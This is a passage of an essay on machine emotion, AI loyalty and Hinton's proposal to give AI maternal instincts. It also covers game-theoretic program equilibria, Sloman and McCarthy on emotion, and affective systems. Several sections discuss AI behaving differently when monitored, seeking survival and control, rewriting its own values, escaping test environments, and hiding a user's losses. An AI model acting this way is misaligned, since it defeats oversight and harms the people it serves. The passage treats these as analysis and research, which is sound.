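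A machine's displays of emotion would be much less informative than a person's. Designers could make a robot's cheeks light up whether or not it intended to keep its word, so a robot's blush would be no reason to trust it. But an engineer can sometimes read a machine's program, while nobody can look inside a person to check for guilt.

### Four substitutes for an emotion

Suppose a bank's software agent manages a pensioner's savings. The bank would earn a $600 commission if the agent moved the savings into a fund that would cost her $1,000. The agent's designers could try four ways of keeping it loyal to her without giving it an emotion.

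They could include her welfare in its goal. If the agent adds the bank's profit to the pensioner's gains or losses, the fund scores 600 − 1,000 = −400 and the agent leaves her savings where they are. Such a goal also covers situations that nobody foresaw. But a commission of $1,500 would raise the score to +500, and the agent would move her savings into the fund. The agent also needs an accurate measure of her welfare. If it relied on how satisfied she said she was, it might learn to hide her losses. Concern for welfare is also not quite the same as loyalty, because an agent that cared equally about everybody might give her savings to a poorer customer.

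An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as "never buy a fund that pays the bank a commission", won't break it for any offer, however large. The pensioner can understand the rule and predict what the agent will do. However, the bank could get around the rule by calling the commission a marketing fee, and the rule would exclude the best fund for her if it paid a commission.

Outside enforcement changes the consequences of disloyalty without changing the agent's motives. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, call a commitment enforced this way "objective" and one that depends on the agent's own motives "subjective". If a regulator fines the bank $5,000 for such sales and detects 20 per cent of them, the expected fine is $1,000 and the sale is unprofitable. If it detects only 10 per cent, the expected fine is $500 and the sale is profitable.

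An intelligent agent might also notice when somebody is checking its behavior. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). Enforcement also requires somebody with power over the agent, and a sufficiently capable machine might have nobody above it.

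The fourth possibility is to let the pensioner's adviser read the agent's code. If the code gives no weight to the bank's commission, she can trust the agent before it has done anything. Readable code thus serves the same purpose as a blush that nobody can fake, and game theorists have worked out what such code can achieve.

### Programs that read each other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

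| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same is true for the second player, so two calculating players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't help, because neither player has a reason to keep the promise.

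In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the rules so that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. One such program, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would meet defection and get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The programs cooperate without repeated play, reputation or guilt.

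CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in one program would make both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that can cooperate without being identical. One of them searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

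*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) suggested a simpler program that simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then stops after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates and every other program in the chain copies it. A program that always defected would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against this program, compared with 3 for cooperating.

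Outside game theory, reading the code may be impossible or unhelpful. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* describes full transparency as often unrealistic, and studies agents that learn only how similar they are to each other. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. The program someone reads may also differ from the one that runs. In a large neural network, the equivalent of the code is billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them whether the machine will keep a promise.

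The method also works better between machines than between machines and people. People cannot submit programs, so CliqueBot would always defect against them. Even when the method works, the machine cooperates only under certain conditions, whereas the nurse stays with a patient who can no longer do anything for her.

### Hinton's mothers

Loyalty becomes a more serious question if machines become more capable than the people they are supposed to serve. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". Egan reported for CNN, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, that Hinton expects any smart AI system to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Hinton thinks attempts to keep such systems submissive will fail because the systems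 will be much smarter than people and will find ways around the restrictions. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

A superintelligent machine might be able to rewrite its own program and remove the instinct. Hinton argues that most such machines would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". According to ABC Color, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 he gave the example of a mother who might want to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct to get up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

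The reasoning is sound if the machine judges the change by its present values and cares enough about people. Suppose it values human survival at 100 and its own freedom at 60, and expects that removing the instinct would gain it freedom but lead to human deaths. By its present values, the change is worth 60 − 100 = −40, so it keeps the instinct. If the two values were reversed, it would remove the instinct. This may be why Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2026 that AI must care more about people than about itself. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

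The argument about rewriting requires only a strong preference, but Hinton's description of real mothers includes emotion. In an interview for TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying and that hormones reward her for looking after it. The cry acts as an interrupt, which gives the baby some control over what she does. A machine could value human welfare highly and still ignore what people asked of it, so Hinton's idea of control may need a similar response to requests as well as the preference. An interrupt with a very high priority would be enough, even without anything like distress.

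Hinton has said that he does not know how to build such an instinct, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable method. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) attempts one by requiring care to come before the machine's own reward, so that crossing the "care boundary" never becomes worthwhile, however valuable the machine's other goals become. The pensioner's agent was unreliable because a large enough reward could outweigh its commitment. This approach removes that problem, but it does so by turning care into a constraint.

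### LeCun, Li and Sutskever

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his post. In LeCun's design, a system can act only to complete objectives that people give it, within built-in guardrails. The two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. He calls such guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists simpler guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

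Most of these are constraints, and none is an emotion. Empathy is closer to a preference. The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's plan for a fixed component that scores how good the state of the world is and could reward a machine for perceiving joy in nearby humans. A machine with only that reward might earn it by drugging people or by watching a party through a camera.

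LeCun and Hinton also disagree more than LeCun's reply suggests, because LeCun relies on machines submitting to people and Hinton thinks that will fail. In an earlier post reported by Futurism, LeCun pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than they are. This is a fair objection to Hinton's claim that mothers and babies are the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But advisers are only slightly smarter than their leaders and also answer to employers and courts, so the comparison may not extend to a superintelligent machine.

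Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, rejected the comparison with mothers the day after Hinton's talk. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said, according to Egan, and she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she described AI as "a tool" when she shared a stage with Hinton at the same conference a year later. Li therefore asks for constraints on the people who build and use AI, since a tool does not need loyalty. Hinton in effect replied by mentioning recent cases of AI systems escaping from companies' closed test environments. Ordinary tools do not do this, so Li's position depends on whether developers can keep very capable systems as tools.

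Her worry about agency is a good one even if they cannot. A baby gets food and comfort from its mother, but she decides where they live and when it goes to bed. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton described the machines as wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the danger that powerful AI will spoil people and make them passive. It describes good caregiving as helping those who receive it become able to care for things themselves. Most human mothers aim to make themselves unnecessary, but it is unclear whether Hinton's machines would ever let people become independent.

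In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview in which he compared emotions to value functions, Ilya Sutskever said that companies should aim for AI "that's robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thinks this may be easier to build than AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He suspects that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself, since that is the most efficient way to do it.

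If Sutskever is right, care would partly be a by-product of intelligence. But a torturer can model a victim's pain accurately without caring about it. Hinton said at Starmus that people give chickens no rights because they think they are cleverer than chickens, which also counts against Sutskever's view. LeCun is more hopeful, and notes that parental instincts lead people and other animals to look after helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

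Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. If there were a trillion AIs and eight billion people, humans would make up less than 1 per cent of the population, and a machine that cared equally about every sentient being would usually put the AIs first. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He also said people might not like the results if a very powerful system cared single-mindedly for sentient life, and suggested limiting the power of the strongest systems.

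Sutskever wants a preference, but he thinks emotions help restrain preferences. He said that people pursue one reward until their emotions make them tire of it, and then they pursue another. This kind of boredom would make a system less single-minded, but it could also make a guardian tire of guarding.

He also finds it "really mysterious" how evolution gave people social desires. A gene could plausibly connect a pleasant smell to a reward, because smells are chemicals that the nose detects. Almost everybody also wants good standing in their community, but no sense organ detects that, and the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He considered whether evolution might reward activity at a fixed place in the brain, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. An engineer who wanted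 to build care for people into a machine would face the same problem, since no sensor can detect a person's welfare either.

### The faults of human attachment

Some critics doubt that maternal instinct is a good model. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many mothers feel no immediate connection with their babies and that the bond often develops over time. This correction is fair, but it may help Hinton's case, because engineers know more about making machines learn than about giving them instincts. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie takes this to mean that machines could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how they behaved when their incentives changed. But hormones do not guarantee how people behave in that situation either,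 and Hinton's proposal depends more on reliable behaviour than on chemistry.

A more serious problem is that human attachment is partial. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, attributes a mother's wish to take her child's place in surgery to her genes, which the child shares. She would not usually want to do the same for a stranger's child. Hinton expects countries to cooperate on maternal AI because all of them want AI to support people, but a machine that loved the citizens of one country as a mother loves her children might be dangerous to everybody else. In Frank's theory, partiality is part of what makes loyalty valuable, since a friend who would leave for anyone in greater need is not much of a friend. For a very powerful machine, impartial concern might be safer than loyalty.

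Others can also exploit attachment. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests because a chick's begging triggers their care whether or not the chick is theirs. A machine that could not ignore human distress would be vulnerable to anyone who could fake it, including other machines. Making the machine more suspicious would reduce this risk but also weaken the control that Hinton wants the baby to have.

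Attachment can turn into resentment when one side feels used. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that controlling and patronising an artificial general intelligence would very probably lead it to rebel, and recommends treating it as parents treat a child whose independence they support. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, also prefers building collaborative relationships with AI to instilling human values in it. This advice makes most sense for a machine that cares how people treat it, and John McCarthy warned against giving machines such human-like motives. Resentment requires a sense of what one deserves, and a machine could put people's welfare above its own survival without tracking what they owed it.

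## Whether emotions would appear unplanned or have to be built in

When Geoffrey Hinton asks developers to give machines maternal instincts, he assumes that machines will otherwise lack them. Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued in *Why robots will have emotions* that robots would develop some emotions without anybody intending it, because the mechanisms that made them intelligent would also produce emotional states. John McCarthy replied that human-like emotions would appear only if engineers made a special effort to build them, and he argued against doing so.

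### How a robot might become upset

Sloman and Croucher's theory starts with motives. Beaudoin and Sloman define a motivator as anything that tends to produce, modify or select actions in light of beliefs. They argue that people have several motivators that do not derive from a single top-level goal, and limited resources for pursuing them. A robot that did many kinds of work would probably be in the same position.

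Suppose a robot is searching an office building after an earthquake. It wants to find survivors, avoid being crushed and finish a map for the human crew, and none of these goals is just a means to another. It also has motive generators, which create new motives when certain conditions hold. When the robot hears a voice behind a wall, a generator creates a motive to reach that person, and the robot stops mapping and starts to dig.

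Then the ceiling cracks. Working out which beams will hold would take several seconds, so the robot relies on what Sloman calls an alarm, a fast mechanism that detects simple patterns and can redirect the whole system at once. The alarm makes the robot back out of the room. Alarms have to be fast, which makes them fairly crude, and this one would have reacted the same way to a loose ceiling tile.

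Outside, the crew tells the robot that a crane will lift the wall at three o'clock and that it should map the east wing until then. But somebody is still alive behind the wall, so the motive generator keeps creating a motive to reach them. The robot has the kind of filter that Beaudoin and Sloman describe, but reaching a trapped person always rates highly enough to get through. Each time, the robot stops mapping, considers digging, finds that it still can't, and resumes mapping. If this takes six seconds and happens every half-minute, the robot loses a fifth of its planning time to a motive it can't act on.

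Sloman and Croucher would call this a disturbance, because one motive disrupts the processes that serve other motives. A person watching might say the robot was upset about leaving somebody behind. Nobody programmed it to be upset. The disturbance came from interactions between the generator, the alarm and the filter, which the robot's designers had good reason to include.

The designers could fix this case by having the generator interrupt only when there was news of the trapped person. The robot could then map without needless interruptions, but it might miss a change they had not thought to count as news, such as the voice getting weaker. If any change could set off the generator, the interruptions would return. Designers can balance these risks for situations they foresee, but a general intelligence would meet many they had not foreseen. This seems the best argument for Sloman and Croucher's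 conclusion, though it supports only occasional disturbances, not a rich emotional life.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) class this as a conflict theory, in which emotions are disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes between goals. Their own theory is also a conflict theory, but it gives the disturbance a function: emotions are simple signals that switch the whole system into a mode that suits how its plans are going. If they are right, the rescue robot's distress is a crude version of something useful, and a better design would use it instead of trying to remove it.

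### What Sloman says he meant

The title of the 1981 paper overstates its argument. Sloman later explained that the mechanisms would inevitably make emotional states possible. Road junctions similarly make traffic jams possible, although nobody builds a junction to cause jams and a quiet town may never have one. He complained that many readers had taken the paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions, which he attributed to wishful thinking.

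Those readers' mistake was understandable. The philosopher Margaret Boden, commenting on a 1996 paper by Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, took it to mean that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system. *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, a blog post by one of the three, quotes her comment with approval. If "emotion" refers to the alarm and the filter, Boden's reading is reasonable, since a robot in a changing world needs something like them. But Sloman uses the word for the disturbances, which the robot would be better off without.

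Sloman also distinguishes having an emotion from feeling it. In *Emotions*, a newsgroup post, Sloman (1990) says that feeling emotions requires additional mechanisms for self-monitoring. The rescue robot could therefore be in an emotional state without noticing. A machine would need a body like ours, or a simulation of its feedback, to have the full human range, including nausea and being startled. But Sloman thinks that a nearly disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when the discovery failed.

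Some emotions are only possible for fairly intelligent creatures. In *Towards a grammar of emotions* (1982), Sloman recalls asking his students whether a goldfish could long for its mother. The goldfish would have to represent its mother, believe that she was not nearby, represent the possibility of being close to her, and want that. Sloman adds that the desire must intrude on whatever else the goldfish is doing, because a desire it could calmly put aside would only be a preference. If he is right, more intelligent machines could have more kinds of emotion. Some emotions would then require intelligence, which is the reverse of the claim that general intelligence requires emotions.

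### Hofstadter and the number 35

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had reached a similar view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He was unimpressed by PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient by raising and lowering numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. Hofstadter thought no direct simulation could approach the complexity of human emotions, which arise indirectly from how the mind is organised. He expected machines to acquire emotions in the same way, as by-products of their structure. He thought nobody would write a subroutine for falling in love, because falling in love involves the whole system and no single part need be responsible for it.

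An anecdote elsewhere in the book illustrates the idea. Two programmers told Hofstadter that their computer slowed down dramatically once about 35 people were using it. He jokingly suggested that they find where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60. The limit came from the way the whole system shared its memory and time among users, so the number wasn't stored anywhere.

This is a good argument against expecting to find a love module in an intelligent machine, but a weaker argument that the machine will fall in love. A computer that shared its memory differently might have slowed down at 200 users or hardly at all. Similarly, a mind organised differently from ours might have other emotions or none.

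Hofstadter also predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a general intelligence, as temperamental as a person, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not get bored or talk about poetry. This is a reason to be cautious about the intuition that human abilities come with human temperament. Hofstadter's supporters can reply that the result doesn't count against his view of general intelligence, because chess turned out not to require it.

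### McCarthy's gate

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) bases his reply to Sloman and Croucher on an account of what emotions do in people. He assumes that people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of. Emotions influence which ideas enter consciousness. Anger, for example, brings in ideas about the person one is angry with and ways of attacking them. McCarthy suggests that hormones do this by opening gates to whole classes of ideas, and that people inherited the mechanism from simpler animals.

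His evidence is a man who believes that the CIA is following him and influencing him by radio. The man can lose these ideas when he takes his medicine and get them back when he stops. Blood chemistry cannot contain a complicated theory about the CIA, but it could let ideas about threats into the man's consciousness from where they are stored elsewhere in his brain. This is suggestive, although the medicine might instead make the man take the ideas less seriously while he remains conscious of them.

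The gate affects conclusions because everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that an extra fact can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable without it. McCarthy thought engineers could certainly build such a gate by storing a number for the robot's level of fear and making the contents of its short-term memory depend on that number.

Suppose a delivery robot can reason with only three ideas at once and chooses those with the highest scores. Each idea's score is its relevance to the delivery plus the robot's level of fear multiplied by how closely the idea is connected with threats.

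| Idea | Relevance | Threat | Score at fear 0 | Score at fear 1 | Score at fear 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is due at five | 8 | 0 | **8** | **8** | 8 |
| There is a dog ahead | 7 | 1 | **7** | **8** | **9** |
| The dog is on a chain | 6 | 0 | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| A dog once bit through a cable | 2 | 5 | 2 | **7** | **12** |
| A side street leads away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | **9** |

The situation is the same in all three cases, and the bold scores mark the ideas the robot reasons with. At fear 0 it considers the deadline, the dog and the chain, and carries on. At fear 1 the memory of the bitten cable displaces the chain, so the robot decides to keep away from the dog. At fear 2 it has forgotten the deadline and thinks only about the dog and how to escape.

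McCarthy called this kind of reaction panic, and he did not want robots to bring ideas into consciousness in such an uncontrolled way. He argued that if a robot has to deal with danger, its designers should include that among its goals and let the robot prioritise it alongside the others. But a robot that can hold only a few ideas at once would still need some way to select them. Giving more weight to ideas about danger when danger is near seems sensible, and if the dog had been loose, the memory of the cable would have been useful. The example therefore supports limiting fear more than leaving it out.

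McCarthy also objected to copying human minds because people's subgoals can become independent of the larger goals that produced them. For example, children learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and keep those ideas when pleasing their parents no longer matters. He said that robots should not let subgoals dominate in this way.

That is easier to ensure when a programmer writes the goals down than when the machine learns them. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end, even though running right had been useful only because it led to the coin. This shows that a feature McCarthy wanted to keep out of robots can appear without anyone building it in, although this feature is not an emotion.

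McCarthy's last objection was that if robots look sad, bored or angry, people will start to treat them as persons, beginning with children. Robots would then probably get some status in human society, which he thought was complicated enough already.

### Where the two sides talk past each other

Sloman and McCarthy would classify the same machines differently. By Sloman's account, the rescue robot's repeated thoughts about the voice are an emotional state. McCarthy would probably not count them as human-like emotion, because the robot has one intrusive motive and no mechanism that lets in a whole class of ideas. McCarthy would say that the builders of the frightened delivery robot had given it a human-like emotional structure, but Sloman calls models of this kind "shallow". *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, 2002) quotes him as saying that a global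 variable for the degree of fear may give the appearance of emotion, but leaves out how emotions emerge from interactions within a complex architecture.

McCarthy's and Sloman's conclusions are more compatible than they look. McCarthy denies that human-like emotions come automatically with human-level intelligence. Sloman accepts that the full range of human emotions would require a body or a simulation of one, which would surely take special effort to build. A robot could have the disturbances Sloman describes without the chemistry McCarthy describes.

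McCarthy and Sloman still disagree about how much control an intelligent robot can have over its own thoughts. McCarthy wants the robot to weigh danger against its other goals. Sloman thinks this takes time, so a quick, crude alarm must sometimes interrupt. Sloman seems to be right when the ceiling cracks. McCarthy could reply that the alarm only has to move the robot's wheels and can leave its reasoning alone, much as people pull a hand off a hot stove before thinking. That would work for falling ceilings, but less well for information that ought to change the robot's plans, such as a voice behind a wall, because that information has to reach the planner.

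McCarthy also wanted robots to have the self-monitoring that Sloman says feeling requires. *Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997) lists kinds of self-observation that a robot would need to behave intelligently, such as keeping a journal of physical and mental events, observing its own goals and knowing how it arrived at its beliefs. McCarthy adds that the robot would not need a human emotional structure. But a robot that observed its goals would presumably notice if one of them kept interrupting the others. It would then have both the disturbance and the self-monitoring, though this would not settle whether the robot experienced anything.

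### An appraisal program and a flooded storeroom

While philosophers argued over whether emotions would emerge, other researchers were building them into programs, many of which work by appraising events. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, which examines a program based on the psychologist Nico Frijda's theory, sets out what would make such a program convincing. People can understand a database program that is "depressed" when nobody asks it questions, but not one that happens to prefer questions beginning with W. The program should also show signs of distraction when something happens that matters as much to it as its current task, even if it does not switch tasks. This makes distraction a design requirement, whereas Sloman and Croucher expected it to arise as a side-effect.

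EMA, which Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch described in 2009, is one of the best-known appraisal programs. According to Li and colleagues, it continually updates its emotional state by assessing threats, progress towards its goals, and differences between predicted and actual events. The results affect whether it keeps, changes or abandons a goal. The factors it assesses include how desirable an event is, how likely it is, who caused it and whether anything can be done about it. An undesirable event produces fear if it may happen, sadness if it has certainly happened, and anger if it is somebody else's fault.

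Suppose a program of this type plays a shopkeeper in a training simulation and sees water coming under the storeroom door. For simplicity, let the strength of each emotion be the value of the stock multiplied by the chance of losing it.

| What the shopkeeper concludes | Chance of losing the stock | Value of the stock | Emotion | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water is getting into the storeroom | 60% | 100 | Fear | 60 |
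| The assistant left a tap running | 60% | 100 | Anger | 60 |
| I can turn the tap off | 10% | 100 | Fear | 10 |
| *Or:* the door is locked and the stock is ruined | 100% | 100 | Sadness | 100 |
| The stock was old anyway | 100% | 40 | Sadness | 40 |

The third and fifth rows illustrate two ways of coping that Marsella and Gratch took from psychology. The shopkeeper can change the situation by turning off the tap, or change its own attitude by deciding that it never much wanted the stock. EMA is meant to model people, who do both, so a simulated shopkeeper that never changed its attitude in this way would be less realistic.

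The second method would be risky for a machine that had to run a real shop. Lowering its values can help a system give up a goal it can't reach, but a machine always able to do this could end any distress by ceasing to care, and might leave the tap running. Li and colleagues report a similar concern, that an AI with negative affect might put regulating its own state ahead of its task.

In this simplified version, the emotion words do not affect which actions the shopkeeper takes. It would still turn off the tap if a programmer deleted the "Emotion" column, because the chances and values determine its actions. The words affect its face and voice, and they help people understand it. Still, the program is less shallow than a single fear variable, because its states follow from its reasoning about what happened and who was responsible.

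### Kismet

Kismet, the robot whose artificial disgust Moss criticised, was a mechanical head with movable ears, eyebrows and lips. Cynthia Breazeal built it at MIT in the late 1990s to interact with people roughly as a baby does with its carers. It had drives for company, stimulation and rest, which rose when it had too little of something and fell when it had enough. It rated whatever it perceived by how arousing and pleasant it was and whether to approach it. Several emotion processes then competed based on these ratings, and the winner determined Kismet's expression and influenced its behaviour. When somebody waved a toy too close to its face, for example, the fear process won and Kismet drew back.

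Breazeal's team designed all of this, choosing the emotions, what set them off and what each one did. Kismet could tell praise from scolding by tone of voice, but it did not understand words and answered in babble. So engineers can build states with several of the functions of emotion into a machine that has very little intelligence. This gives some support to McCarthy's view that building emotion and building intelligence are separate projects.

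People's reactions to Kismet also suggest that McCarthy was right about how people would respond to such robots. When Breazeal's team asked volunteers to scold Kismet, it lowered its head and looked sad. Several of the women stopped at once, looked at the experimenter in anguish and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty", even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Breazeal considered such responses useful because they encourage people to adjust their behaviour to the robot's needs, whereas McCarthy thought they were a good reason not to build such robots.

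### Agents with and without affect

Kismet could show that built-in emotions affect people, but not that they make a machine better at solving problems. To test that, researchers have to compare machines that differ only in whether they have the emotion. Matthias Scheutz, who worked with Sloman in Birmingham, made some of the most direct comparisons.

In experiments that Scheutz and Sloman published in 2001, simulated agents competed to survive. Some had a simple affective state like hunger, which made food attract them more strongly as their energy ran down. Suppose, for example, that food pulls an agent forward with a strength of 2 when it has eaten and 6 when it is starving, and that an obstacle always pushes it back with a strength of 4. If the food is behind the obstacle, a well-fed agent stays away (2 − 4 = −2), while a starving one takes the risk (6 − 4 = +2) without needing a plan.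 Scheutz and Sloman found that simple states like this could control agents effectively and were likely to evolve in some competitive environments.

Scheutz and Brian Logan also compared affective agents with agents that could deliberate about what to do. The two types did best in different kinds of environment. One would expect this if deliberation uses up resources. A plan that finds five extra units of food is worth making if making it uses two units of energy, but not if it uses six.

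In *Useful Roles of Emotions in Artificial Agents* (2004), Scheutz listed a dozen functions that emotion might have in a machine, including raising alarms, managing goals and controlling memory. He then tested emotional control in agents that competed for resources and found that it improved their performance in some circumstances.

These results are good evidence that internal states requiring little computation can help an agent with limited computing power. They are weaker evidence about emotion in general intelligence, partly because hunger is affect but not an emotion. If the agents without hunger have no other way to take their energy level into account, their defeat shows that a hungry agent should look harder for food, which few people would dispute. A fairer opponent would read its energy level and calculate how much risk to take. If it calculated the same weights as the hungry agents,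 its designers could reasonably say it has hunger too.

Scheutz later tested emotional expression in a real robot, in a 2006 experiment with Paul Schermerhorn and others. A person and a robot had to complete a joint task before time ran out, and teams did significantly better when the robot's voice expressed emotion. In Hamacher's assembly task, an expressive robot had slowed people down. The results may differ because Scheutz's volunteers needed to know that time was short and could hear it in the robot's stressed voice. The assembly robot's apology was pleasant but gave people no such useful information.

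### Module or merger

If emotion has to be built in, it could be a separate part of the machine or a feature of every part. Alvarado and colleagues at IBM wanted an emotion mechanism that affected the whole system. They rejected Sloman's view of emotion as a by-product because they thought it had too many functions. In their view, emotion coordinates different levels of control, makes responses to new situations flexible, gives experience its first meaning, and helps an agent acquire goals and act on them. Without such a mechanism, they argued, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and write a response for each.

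That does not follow, because a general scheduler can settle conflicts that nobody anticipated by comparing importance and urgency. Alvarado and colleagues make a better point about good moods. Psychologists have found that people in a positive mood learn and solve problems better in some tasks, and neither alarms nor disturbances seem to explain this. These findings are about people, however, and may not apply to machines. Alvarado and colleagues concede that designers could call the coordinating process in a computer something else, but add that its function would be the same. Sloman could agree and still deny that this function requires emotions.

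Pessoa goes further in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* (2017) and argues that designers should merge emotion with every part of a robot's architecture. In a modular rescue robot, the hearing system might identify a voice, an emotion module might rate it as important, and the planner might act on the rating. In a merged design, importance would affect the hearing itself, so the robot would pick out a faint voice under rubble that it would miss in a quiet office. In a longer 2019 paper, Pessoa suggested that nobody could build a sophisticated AI from separate cognitive and emotional modules, and proposed a hypothetical test of this, modelled on Turing's, called the Dolores test.

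Pessoa argues, mainly from neuroscience, that the brain has no clean border between emotional and cognitive regions, because areas such as the amygdala are very widely connected and take part in both kinds of process. This is a good reason to doubt that emotion is a module in people, but a weaker reason to avoid modules in a robot, because evolution had to modify existing brains a little at a time, while an engineer can design a robot from scratch.

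It is also hard to say what would count as merging. The module in the example could send its ratings back to the hearing system as well as on to the planner, and the robot would then listen harder near rubble. With enough such connections, a module would do everything Pessoa asks for, and the disagreement would be about whether to describe it as a separate part. He could answer that it would need so many connections that calling it a module would be misleading.

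Another difficulty is that Pessoa may want to spread something other than emotion through the system. His 2019 paper describes the aim as making the significance of percepts, plans and actions part of every computation. A route planner that avoids expensive roads already lets significance shape its calculations, but nobody thinks it has emotions. The attention mechanism in a language model also weighs relevance at every step, as described earlier. These examples support Pessoa's claim that evaluation works well when it is part of every computation, but they weaken his reasons for calling it emotion.

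Merging emotion into every computation would also make the claim harder to test. Scheutz could remove hunger from an agent and observe the effect because hunger was a separate setting. If emotion were part of every computation, removing it would break the robot whether or not emotion itself was useful. Sloman found the same problem in the evidence from brain damage.

### Recent systems

The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how far engineers have got. It lists 12 functions of artificial emotion and grades the progress on each:

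| Grade | Functions |
|---|---|
| Mature | Producing output in a requested emotional style |
| Partial | Expressing emotion to keep people engaged; learning from human ratings; remembering emotionally important events for longer |
| Early | States based on reward, such as the iCub's caution at low charge; emotional dimensions that a model discovers for itself; changing attention or strategy |
| Absent | Truthful reports of the machine's own affect; agreed tests; drives based on bodily needs; a safety control on emotion; a complete system in an open-ended general intelligence |

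The only function the survey grades as mature is a kind of display. Some of the other grades are debatable. The survey lists self-preserving drives as absent, but engineers have made a start on them. Kismet had drives, and Arkin describes experiments with drives such as hunger and fear in robots ranging from six-legged walkers to humanoids. These drives did not keep the robots alive, which may explain the grade.

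One of the newer systems gives each of a character's memories two codes, one for its meaning and one for its emotional tone. The system breaks each question to the character into parts and searches its memories by meaning, emotion or both. On a test of whether a language model playing a character shows the right personality type, this raised accuracy from 37.5 to 50 per cent. The gain is substantial, but emotional information should be expected to help when the task is to imitate emotional people. Another system, NEMO, has a component that changes the order of a robot's subtasks according to its emotional state. This is closer to what Simon and Sloman had in mind, though the survey grades the evidence for it as early.

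Li and colleagues conclude that efficient tools probably do not need emotion, while an autonomous general intelligence that lives among people probably does. By emotion they mean a controlled system of internal drives and evaluations. They also report Yann LeCun's argument that autonomous machines will inevitably have equivalents of emotions, because they will have one component that measures how bad their situation is and another that predicts how bad it will become. Sloman and Croucher reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In LeCun's account, designers would deliberately build in both components, and emotions are inevitable only because he counts these evaluations as emotions.

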